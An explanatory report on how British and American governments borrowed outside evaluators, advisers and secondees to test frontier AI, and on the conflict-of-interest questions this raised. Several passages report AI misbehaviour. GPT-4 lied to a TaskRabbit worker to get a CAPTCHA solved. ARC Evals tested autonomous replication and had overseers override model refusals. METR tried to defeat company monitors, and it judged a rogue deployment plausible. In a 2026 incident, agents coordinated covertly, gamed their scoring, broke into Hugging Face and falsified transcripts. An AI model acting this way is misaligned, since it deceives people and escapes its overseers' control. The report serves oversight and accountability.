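# How governments borrowed outside expertise to test advanced AI in 2023

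## Why governments needed outside help to test AI in 2023

In 2023 the governments of the United Kingdom and the United States took on the new job of testing the most capable AI models for abilities that could do serious harm. Neither had the staff for it. Most people who knew how to do this work were at AI companies, universities or small nonprofits, so the two governments commissioned outside organisations, appointed advisers, took people on loan and offered research money. This let testing begin within months, but it also brought in people with ties to the companies whose models were being tested, or to funders with firm views about which risks matter most. Critics have since questioned this trade-off.

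A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was the best known in 2023. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, used here to judge risk. It does not end in a pass or a fail. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the British effort, wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that its testers would not label any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

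Companies already tested their own models, and OpenAI had published a summary of its GPT-4 safety tests. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the UK's testing body, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) hearing that this work was an earnest effort. He objected that the companies were "marking their own homework". The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) added that nobody outside the companies could verify the results, and that some tests involve national security and need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

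### What it takes to test a model

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Hogarth's team became in November 2023, tests for risks such as a model helping an inexperienced person carry out a biological attack. Its staff first work out which steps would stop such a person and what help would get them past. Subject experts write marking guides for questions about those steps. A second language model grades the tested model's answers, and staff calibrate its marks against those of human experts.

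These automated tests are quick, but they do not resemble the way people use a model. Experts therefore follow up with red-teaming, in which they try to draw harmful behaviour out of the system. The most laborious method is a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. To test hacking skills, testers connect the model to software tools and have it try to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer. AISI estimated that the automated round takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that the most thorough expert testing takes several weeks.

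Testing advanced AI requires people with rare skills. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed after a better prompt, some extra training or access to the right tools. Testers call the effort to find the most a model can do "elicitation". A low score can therefore result from either a weak model or unskilled testing. A government with unskilled testers would get reassuring but unreliable results, so it could not just quickly retrain a few generalists. It also needed specialists in biology or computer security, who are seldom also machine-learning engineers.

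Testers also need computing power to train models further and study their inner workings. The British team first got this computing power by working with the prime minister's data science unit.

Access was harder to get, because money alone could not secure it. AISI wanted regular technical talks with each company's own testers, the ability to switch safeguards off, and a version of each model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Only the developer could grant these things, and no UK law required it to. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised early access under a voluntary commitment. The government was therefore relying on the goodwill of the companies whose products it meant to examine.

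Finally, testers need some agreement on what to measure, and in 2023 there was little. DSIT found no common standard of quality or consistency in developers' safety research, and only a few private organisations evaluating the most advanced systems. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that builds AI models, told the same Lords hearing that the frameworks for measuring reliability were "very underdeveloped". Brooks had a commercial stake in how such rules turned out, but AISI's later account supports him. After about a year of testing, AISI still considered how far a test can bring out a model's full abilities to be an open scientific question. New civil servants had no manual to learn from, so governments needed the people who were inventing the methods. Inventing a test of dangerous abilities also involves deciding which dangers to look for.

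### The starting point in London and Washington

The main events fell within eight months of 2023:

- March: OpenAI released GPT-4.
- April: the UK government committed an initial £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 18 June: the government named Hogarth as its chair, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.
- 7 September: the body changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce and announced its first advisers and partners.
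- 30 October: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave testing duties to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.
- 1 and 2 November: the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. While it was on, the UK turned the Taskforce into the permanent AI Safety Institute, and the US announced an AI Safety Institute of its own at NIST.

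Hogarth had about nineteen weeks between his appointment and a summit at which his team needed something to show. That was too little time for a government to train its own specialists.

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher, according to the first progress report by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD in April to join. Hogarth gave the Lords the same figure five days after that report and repeated it in a progress report by AISI (2024), by which time the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

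The number should be read with some caution because it comes from Hogarth, whose job was to improve on it, and a low starting point made later progress look better. It also covers only one department. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and other parts of the state had experts on cyber and biological attacks, and Hogarth told the Lords that he meant to draw on them. But even with several more machine-learning researchers elsewhere in Whitehall, the state would have been nowhere near able to run the kind of testing that AISI later described.

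NIST, by contrast, had relevant experience but lacked money for the new work. It had spent more than a century on the science of measurement, and in January 2023 it had published a framework for managing AI risk. According to Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024), it had about 3,400 staff and an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion. But its budget request for fiscal 2024 set aside only $5 million for AI research, while the UK was putting £100 million into its Taskforce.

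The executive order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for red-teaming, start work on benchmarks for judging harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and help make testing environments available (Federal Register, 2023). Companies building the most powerful models had to report their red-teaming results to the government. Until NIST issued its guidance, those reports would cover whatever tests the companies had run on the listed dangers, using their own methods. For a time, the government would therefore rely on companies' assessments of their own models, the practice Hogarth had complained about.

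No funding followed the order. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in testing AI systems, told VentureBeat that the US institute was an "unfunded mandate". Congress then cut NIST's fiscal 2024 budget by 10%, according to Representative Zoe Lofgren in Nextgov's *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding* (2024), and the agency froze hiring (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). In *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (2024), NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, asked Congress for $50 million to carry out the order and run the institute. She also said that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars.

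The UK government had money but no researchers, while the US government had measurement scientists but very little new money. The UK could therefore hire and pay for help, while NIST had more reason to look for people whose wages someone else would cover. In *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023), the federal advisory committee NAIAC gave an early warning about this danger. It argued that the institute needed "hard funding" for full-time researchers and computing, and that outside volunteers should not be the only ones leading its sensitive work. The order also directed the Department of Energy, which had testing duties of its own, to consult AI laboratories, academics and third-party evaluators, and to use existing solutions.

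The American shortage has continued. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has an operating budget of $15 million, according to the think tank IFP, against an estimated need of at least $84 million a year. Government access to companies' models also remains voluntary. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their strongest models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

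### The forms of borrowing

"Outside help" covers several arrangements, which differ in who pays and who gives the instructions. A government can commission an organisation that is neither the developer nor part of the state to evaluate a model, as the UK Taskforce did with ARC Evals, a nonprofit testing team. It can also appoint advisers, as the Taskforce did with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, or hire staff from companies and research groups.

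A secondee is a person lent to government for a fixed time who keeps their job with the home employer. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang joined the Taskforce as secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit they had co-founded. DSIT also hoped for secondees from the AI companies. In the United States, the usual route is an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (an IPA assignment), and the home organisation may keep paying the salary. An externally paid fellow works in a government office but is paid by a foundation or nonprofit. With a research award, the government funds a university or institute to study a problem, as NIST planned to do in late 2023.

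The usual terms look like this, though individual contracts vary:

| Form | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned evaluator | Government, under contract | Government sets the question; the evaluator chooses much of the method | Depends on the contract; the evaluator often keeps its tools |
| Adviser | Government, or nobody | The adviser | Government, which can ignore the advice |
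| Direct hire | Government | Government | Government |
| Secondee or IPA assignee | Home employer, government or both | Government, day to day | Government, as a rule; the know-how goes home with the secondee |
| Externally paid fellow | Outside funder | The host office | The host office |
| Research award | Government | The researcher, within agreed terms | Usually the researcher's institution, which can publish |

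Direct hiring is the simplest arrangement on paper because one party pays the staff, directs their work and owns the results. A new official may still hold shares in a former employer or hope to return to it. One organisation may pay secondees and fellows while another directs them, and readers of the finished work may not know that the first was involved. The Taskforce named its partners in its September report but gave no terms, such as what it would pay them or who would own the tests.

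Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, comes up often in disputes about these arrangements. It is financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has funded research and policy work on risks from advanced AI, alongside causes such as global health and farm-animal welfare.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good they can. Some members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI, while others focus on poverty, disease or the treatment of animals.

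### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

Critics of governments' use of outside experts have made two different charges that are easily confused. One is conflict of interest, which means a private interest that could affect, or reasonably appear to affect, how someone carries out a public duty. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes it as "a conflict between the public duties and private interests of a public official". An official who owns shares in a company she is about to test has a conflict before she has decided anything. The interest doesn't have to change her decisions, so she still has a conflict if she goes on to treat the company harshly.

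Development Asia (2023) distinguishes real conflicts of interest from apparent ones and from potential ones, which would arise if the official's duties changed. The UK government used nearly the same three categories when it appointed Hogarth, an investor in the technology he would oversee.

Regulatory capture happens to an institution. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define it as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes their definition in full. The charge barely fits the British case by that strict standard, because the AI Safety Institute was not a regulator, as DSIT pointed out, and a charitable foundation is not a regulated industry.

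In a looser sense, capture means that a public body comes to serve the interests or outlook of those it oversees, whether through pressure, reward or shared thinking. Carpenter and Moss quote a newspaper columnist who used the word this way after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill to describe agencies that "come to identify with the regulated industry". This is the sense that matters for AI testing, because officials and the people whose systems they tested often came from the same small field. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, warned the House of Lords in September 2023 of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" by large technology companies with an interest in keeping their systems closed.

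Conflicts of interest and policy capture can occur separately. An official can declare a conflict and stand aside from the decisions it touches, which may leave the institution unharmed. An agency whose staff have no financial ties can still absorb the assumptions of the people it talks to every day. The two problems are linked because unresolved conflicts may lead to private interests capturing policy, according to the OECD's *Conflict of interest* page.

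Conflicts of interest and capture also require different evidence. A list of someone's shareholdings and employers is enough to show a conflict. Showing capture requires a record of decisions that lean the same way over time, and Carpenter conceded in ProMarket that there are no agreed warning signs for it. The UK Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute after about half a year, leaving very little record from which to prove a consistent lean.

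## Commissioning outside evaluators: ARC Evals and the UK's partner organisations

The UK Taskforce could start testing most quickly by commissioning people who already did it. In September 2023 it announced that it would work closely with ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit. ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. In December 2023 it became a separate organisation and renamed itself METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

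A government that commissions a team like this gets a set of tasks, software for running a model through them, and people experienced in drawing out what a model can do. It also gets their opinion of how much the results prove. Any unreleased models to be tested have to come from the developer, because the evaluator has none.

### How ARC Evals tested for autonomous replication

ARC Evals wanted to know whether a model could survive and spread without human help, which it called "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

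- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install itself on new machines and make improvements to itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not make breaking out of the developer's control part of the definition, so that the test would still be useful if someone leaked or stole the model. They worried that a system able to pay for its own copies might end up with thousands or millions of them, and that nobody could then limit the harm.

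A language model only produces text, so ARC Evals wrote a program, known as scaffolding, to turn the text into actions. The program gave the model a goal and a list of commands. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose a command, which the program ran on a virtual machine or in a simple web browser. The program then added the result to the next prompt, and the cycle repeated until the model gave an answer or got stuck. In the more elaborate version, the model could also assign parts of the task to new copies of itself.

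The team built four such agents. Two used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, one used an earlier, unreleased GPT-4, and one used Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Each agent attempted the same 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest task was to find a password in a computer's files, and one of the hardest was to retrain an open model to handle longer texts. ARC Evals picked tasks that it considered easier than ARA, so an agent that failed most of them was very unlikely to be capable of ARA.

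Human overseers watched the runs and intercepted any message that would have reached a real person. They also bypassed refusals, which would have hidden the abilities the team was measuring. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to turn down unethical requests, so when an agent wrote that it could not do a task, the overseer replaced that sentence with a promise to make a plan and let the agent continue. One task was to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into revealing a university password. In one run of that task, overseers overrode about 6% of the agent's actions.

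The agents completed nine of the 48 runs and partly completed three more. All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read stories. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

Some of the failures were elementary. In more than a hundred actions on the password-stealing task, a GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the same name, made a login page that looked nothing like the real one, and then got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site. The Claude agent, which had to keep its own controlling program running, issued a command that would have killed that program if it had been running on the same machine.

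Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from capable of ARA. They also thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get these models close to it without fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The finding is solid for the four agents, but it is much weaker evidence about the underlying models because, as the team acknowledged, better scaffolding or some fine-tuning could turn the same model into a stronger agent. The team added that its tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, such as ones trained with 100 times more effective computing power, unless someone also ran tests during training.

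ARC Evals published transcripts of the runs but not the agents' code. A government that wanted to repeat the work would have needed ARC Evals' help, or engineers able to rebuild the software.

### What access ARC Evals had

OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4 before its release, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's summary of its safety tests. ARC put the model on a rented cloud server with a little money and an account for running a language model. It then tested whether the model could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. ARC found the model ineffective at these tasks.

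The system card describes one example in detail. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors, so it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model clearly deceived a person to get something done, but this was one step in a much longer sequence that GPT-4 still could not complete.

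ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, and OpenAI did not give it the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the released model could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and that weaknesses in these areas had limited the versions ARC tested. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the released model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge that model.

ARC Evals later tested the released version, which completed a few more tasks than the early one. OpenAI had trained it further in between to make it more helpful and less harmful, and Kinniment and colleagues suspected that this had also made it better at the ARA tasks. If they were right, even a well-run test of an early version can understate what the released version can do.

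Less is public about the work on Claude. The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that ARC Evals had also assessed Anthropic's systems before release, but Claude 1.3 is the only one for which ARC Evals published detailed results.

After ARC Evals changed its name to METR, it objected to people calling its work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. The team had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to influence a release, and METR said it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation.

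A government commission could, in principle, fix some of this. The leading companies had promised the Frontier AI Taskforce deep access to their models, and the Taskforce could decide what to ask evaluators and receive their findings directly. But the access came more slowly than the partnerships, and at the end of October, two days before the summit, the Taskforce was still working with the companies to secure it.

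### The UK's eleven partners

The Taskforce described the roles of six organisations in September. By 30 October it had 11 partners:

| Organisation | What it is | What the Taskforce said it would supply |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Nonprofit evaluation team | Assessments of risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit AI safety research group | Help with the same work; no separate task named |
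| RAND | Nonprofit research institute | Help with the same work; no separate task named |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity research and consulting firm | Study of risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Nonprofit that develops ways to govern technology | Two secondees to develop tests of social effects |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI | Links with, and support for, the wider scientific community |
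| Advai | British company that tests AI systems | Not stated in either progress report |
| Faculty | British AI company | Not stated in either progress report |
| Gryphon Scientific | American biosecurity consultancy | Not stated in either progress report |
| Apollo Research | Group that tests models for deceptive behaviour | Study of how people might lose control of AI systems |
| OpenMined | Nonprofit that builds open-source tools for managing access to AI | Shared infrastructure for safety research across governments and research groups |

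The Taskforce used the word "partner" loosely. ARC Evals had a test it could run, and the Collective Intelligence Project lent people. Heidy Khlaaf, who ran Trail of Bits' part, specialised in evaluating safety-critical software and had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, while at OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's job sounds closer to outreach than to testing. In September the Taskforce said only that it would be "engaging with" Redwood and RAND, and in October it listed both as partners without explaining what had changed.

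The Taskforce did not explain in its two progress reports how it chose these organisations. The reports contain no selection criteria and no mention of a competition. In the September report, the Taskforce invited other organisations to put themselves forward through an online form, but it did not say how officials would judge them.

The October report did not give the fees or other terms missing from the September report, so the two reports do not show which partners the government paid. The Frontier AI Taskforce said its spending followed the same Treasury controls as other departmental spending and its costs would appear in DSIT's annual accounts. A departmental total would not show what a particular evaluator received or had to deliver. METR now lists the UK's AI Security Institute as a funder but gives no amount or date.

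Haste probably explains some of this. A full tendering process would have taken much of the time before the summit, and some of this work had few plausible bidders. But haste does not explain why the terms were not published. A short list of partners, fees and tasks would have taken an afternoon to publish and would have answered many of the later questions about influence.

### How neutral the evaluators were

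The Taskforce argued in September that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests. It may have meant itself, but it was asking outside organisations to do part of this work, so they have to be neutral third parties too.

Several of the people involved had worked for the companies. Khlaaf and ARC's co-founder Paul Christiano had both been at OpenAI, and Christiano also joined the Taskforce's advisory board. The Taskforce's research team included people with experience at two of its partners, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The Taskforce said its appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but the progress reports do not say whether anyone checked the partner organisations in a similar way.

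None of this shows that anybody softened a result. Someone who has tested models inside OpenAI knows where the weak points are likely to be, and may be a tougher examiner than a stranger. The worry is more about a looser kind of capture, in which evaluators think like the developers, and this could affect which risks they choose to test.

ARC Evals and METR have a good record of financial independence from AI companies. METR says it has never accepted funding from them. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Philanthropy also funded the earlier work, with Open Philanthropy recommending about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022. A funder like this may have its own views on AI risk, but it has no AI product to sell.

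Beth Barnes, METR's founder, described the arrangement's weaknesses in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, writing that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Companies gave it free use of their models, both for evaluations and for its general research. It was also open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it still has the free access, which is valuable. Barnes also explained that METR has to compete with the companies for researchers, whose pay has risen sharply, so it is under constant pressure to raise more money.

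The evaluators were in a much weaker position on access to unreleased models, which donors cannot buy. A developer that disliked a report could decline to take part the next time. It could also limit what the evaluator published. METR still has to keep a good deal confidential. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy, which cover its relationships with AI companies, its policy work and its funding as well as the models. Companies would be unlikely to share secrets without such rules, but the rules also make it harder for outsiders to check how independent METR is.

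ARC Evals (now METR) was neutral in one important respect, since it gained nothing if GPT-4 sold well. But it could not act as an independent inspector, because OpenAI decided which versions it saw and what it could do with them. The label "neutral third party" therefore implied more independence than the evaluators themselves claimed. METR accurately declined to call its work an audit, which is to its credit.

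The UK soon relied less on borrowed testers. By early 2024 its AI Safety Institute had begun testing advanced models before release. Although the testers now worked in government, they still needed the companies' permission.

### METR's standing in 2026

METR is now one of the main organisations that companies and governments turn to for outside testing. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That year it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. In three-week exercises, it also tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing computers for a way in. METR believes they reached no sensitive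 information.

METR's access has improved a great deal since 2023. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts. Three years earlier, the GPT-4 agent had failed to get a fake login page online. In the 2026 report, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission, but it did not think they could have made one highly robust against efforts to stop it.

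The four companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier deals. They could leave without anyone announcing it at any time before they approved the release of their confidential information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and its willingness to fight over redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

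The same difficulty came up under more pressure in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

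METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had worked out how to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. The attack grew out of that search and seems to have been meant mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. There was far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR described as often unreliable.

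Following its usual policy, METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and spent credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI decided which questions and dates the investigation would cover. It could redact any non-public information except the basic scope and terms of the arrangement. It allowed METR to publish 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. METR said that anything else OpenAI removed that was important to METR's conclusions was noted in the text. It also disclosed that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings.

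The investigation's limited scope left out a good deal. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. Agents also compromised OpenAI's own computers after 13 July, the last day the investigation covered. METR did not examine OpenAI's handling of the incident or its plans to prevent another, and it did not see the company's own report before publication. A government would most want an outside opinion on these matters because they concern the company's conduct.

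OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* nevertheless cites the investigation as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI also pointed to the investigation when Representative Greg Casar asked about the incidents. Casar (2026) replied that the answer was insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood for what he called their "independent audit". METR had already answered part of this question publicly, stating that OpenAI had set the limits of the investigation and could redact the report.

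## Hiring researchers and taking secondees

ARC Evals and the other partners could supply tests, but the UK Taskforce also wanted its own researchers to run them, question the results and repeat the work for the next model. It had one such researcher in June 2023. Over the next eight months it added academics who kept their university jobs, secondees from a partner organisation, and people who left AI companies to work for the government.

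### The terms on which people joined

Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became the Frontier AI Taskforce's first research director in September 2023. He kept his post as an associate professor, and the Taskforce did not publish how he would divide his week between the two jobs. An academic post like his helps independence because the holder's career does not depend on pleasing ministers or AI companies. He was still a research director in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

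David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, had a looser role, which Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described as consultative. He helped the Taskforce plan its research before the November summit, then returned to academia and advocacy after about six months. Hogarth (2024) announced Krueger's departure and the start of testing on unreleased models in the same report, *AI Safety Institute*. A consultant like Krueger can criticise the government afterwards, but when the results came in, he would not be there to explain the choices he had helped make about what to study.

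Rumman Chowdhury stayed for an even shorter time. The Taskforce announced in October 2023 that she would help develop its work on AI's social effects. She ran Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems, and had led a large public red-teaming event that summer. By early February 2024 she and the institute had agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had collaborated with the AI company DeepMind since its early days, then joined to lead the work on social effects.

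Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang also came to build tests of social effects, as secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project. Secondees usually have to consider what their home employer wants, because they expect to go back. Siddarth and Huang had co-founded theirs, so the decision to lend them was more or less their own. The conflict of interest looks mild because the organisation sold no AI models, but it had its own ideas about how society should govern technology, and they held those ideas while designing the government's tests.

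The full hires left their old jobs. Jade Leung joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had led governance work, including safety protocols for the company's future models. Geoffrey Irving joined in early 2024 from Google DeepMind, where he had led a team working on keeping very capable AI systems aligned with human aims, and before that he had led a safety team at OpenAI. Others had worked at Microsoft or at AI safety nonprofits. At least formally, they answered only to the government and had no employer to return to. They were also the recruits most likely to know the people whose models they would be testing.

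### Counting years of experience

The Frontier AI Taskforce measured its progress by adding up the years its researchers had spent working on frontier AI. The total rose from three years to more than 50 in 11 weeks, and to 150 seven weeks later. The Taskforce described the second increase as tripling "the capacity of our research team".

| Date | Years of experience | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
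| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 September 2023 | More than 50 | Not stated |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | Not stated |
| January 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not stated | More than 30 |
| 2026 | Not stated | More than 100 |

The rise was fast for a government department, but a total of 50 years' experience could describe very different teams, such as five people with ten years each or 25 with two. The Taskforce gave no headcount in 2023. If the January figures cover the same people, the average researcher had a little over seven years' experience. At that average, the team had about seven researchers in September and about 20 in October. Going from one researcher to seven is still a big improvement, but it sounds much less impressive than 50 years of experience.

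The Taskforce also never defined a year of frontier experience. Hogarth credited Irving with eight years in machine learning, while Irving, in *Why I joined AISI*, written the same year, counted ten years in AI and machine learning. The Taskforce didn't say whether it counted Gal in full while he kept his Oxford job, or whether it counted consultants and secondees at all. Most of these choices would have changed the total by several years.

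Counting years of experience also undervalues some junior staff. Nitarshan Rajkumar, originally the team's only researcher, had three years' experience, so he would have made up 2% of the October total. But he had been in the department before Hogarth arrived, and he was helping to hire the first staff in July. If he had left, the team would have lost far more than 2% of its knowledge of how to get things done in Whitehall.

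The total also doesn't show how long people stayed. It rose from 150 to 168 over the winter, while Krueger and Chowdhury were leaving. If one researcher with eight years' experience replaces another, the total stays the same, even though the newcomer has to learn the job. Growth had slowed sharply by then, from 100 years added in the seven weeks before the summit to 18 in about three months. In February 2024, Hogarth still called the total the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator. The next progress report gave only a headcount, which is easier to interpret but doesn't measure turnover either. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff.

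### Pay and recruitment rules

The Taskforce admitted that it could not match AI companies' pay and said it would compete "on mission". It still paid very well by civil service standards. The institute's first adverts, in November 2023, offered £85,000 to £135,000, while the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to the technology news site The Stack. The same article cited a 2018 newspaper report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million.

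Officials fitted these salaries into the civil service by splitting them into a base salary and an allowance. In an advert for research scientists that closed in August 2024, the AI Safety Institute offered a base of £42,495 to £68,770 plus an allowance of £42,505 to £66,230. The employer's pension contribution, averaging 27%, applied only to the base. The job lasted 12 to 24 months. Applicants had to be available at least four days a week and could face a coding test, a take-home task and four interviews.

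The advert also labelled the post "not fair and open", a technical term. The civil service normally has to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions. Below the senior grades, departments can make most of these exceptions themselves, usually for up to two years. In the year to March 2024, 6,977 of the 98,328 people who joined the civil service did so by exception, according to the Civil Service Commission (2024), which regulates recruitment. Asked about its recent exceptions, DSIT replied that many were for short-term technical staff at the institute (*Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024*).

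Higher-paid jobs need the Civil Service Commission's approval, and requesting it for each candidate was too slow. Recruits in this field expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). From 2024 the Commission therefore tried "class approvals" with the institute. The Commission agreed in advance on the type of job and the selection method, and the institute could then appoint people who met those conditions without asking again, but had to report each appointment afterwards.

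In the return for April to September 2025, the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom the institute took on this way, all for 24 months. Pay Band 2 is the level of a civil service director, and the list includes research engineers and software engineers. Class approvals show how an emergency arrangement became a normal way to staff the institute, though they came too late to explain the speed of hiring in 2023.

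Open competition protects the public against officials who give jobs to their friends. A coding test and several technical interviews are a decent substitute for keeping out incompetent candidates, but they do much less to prevent a narrow outlook. In October 2023 Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join". People who recruit through their friends in a small field will probably end up with colleagues who already agree about which risks matter.

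Secondment also helped the institute get round civil service nationality rules, which exclude many foreign researchers. In its August 2024 advert, the institute told them to apply anyway, because it might second them from their current employer or from "a third party organisation". A third party could then employ someone mainly to work for the government, which would make it harder for outsiders to see who the researcher's legal employer was.

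### The rules on leaving

A researcher on a two-year contract has to think about the next job almost from the start, and AI developers are among the most obvious employers. The Taskforce promised in 2023 that everyone it appointed would be subject to the standard business appointment rules, which govern what civil servants may do after they leave. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* gives three reasons for the rules: an official might favour a company in the hope of a job there, might exploit government contacts after leaving, or might bring a new employer sensitive information about policy or competitors.

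The rules cover both fixed-term and permanent staff. They apply for two years after a senior civil servant leaves and normally for one year after anyone else does. Below the very top grades, leavers have to apply for permission only if, for example, they had official dealings with the new employer in the previous two years or have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Someone who had tested unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly have to apply before joining either.

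The leaver's own department then decides. It can impose a waiting period, ban lobbying or require the person to stand aside from certain work, for up to two years after the last day of service. In serious cases it can advise that the job is unsuitable. The accompanying Cabinet Office guidance treats a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor, since the person already had experience in the field before joining government. That is reasonable for an accountant but an odd fit for someone hired from an AI company to test AI companies' models, because critics worry about that very return to the industry.

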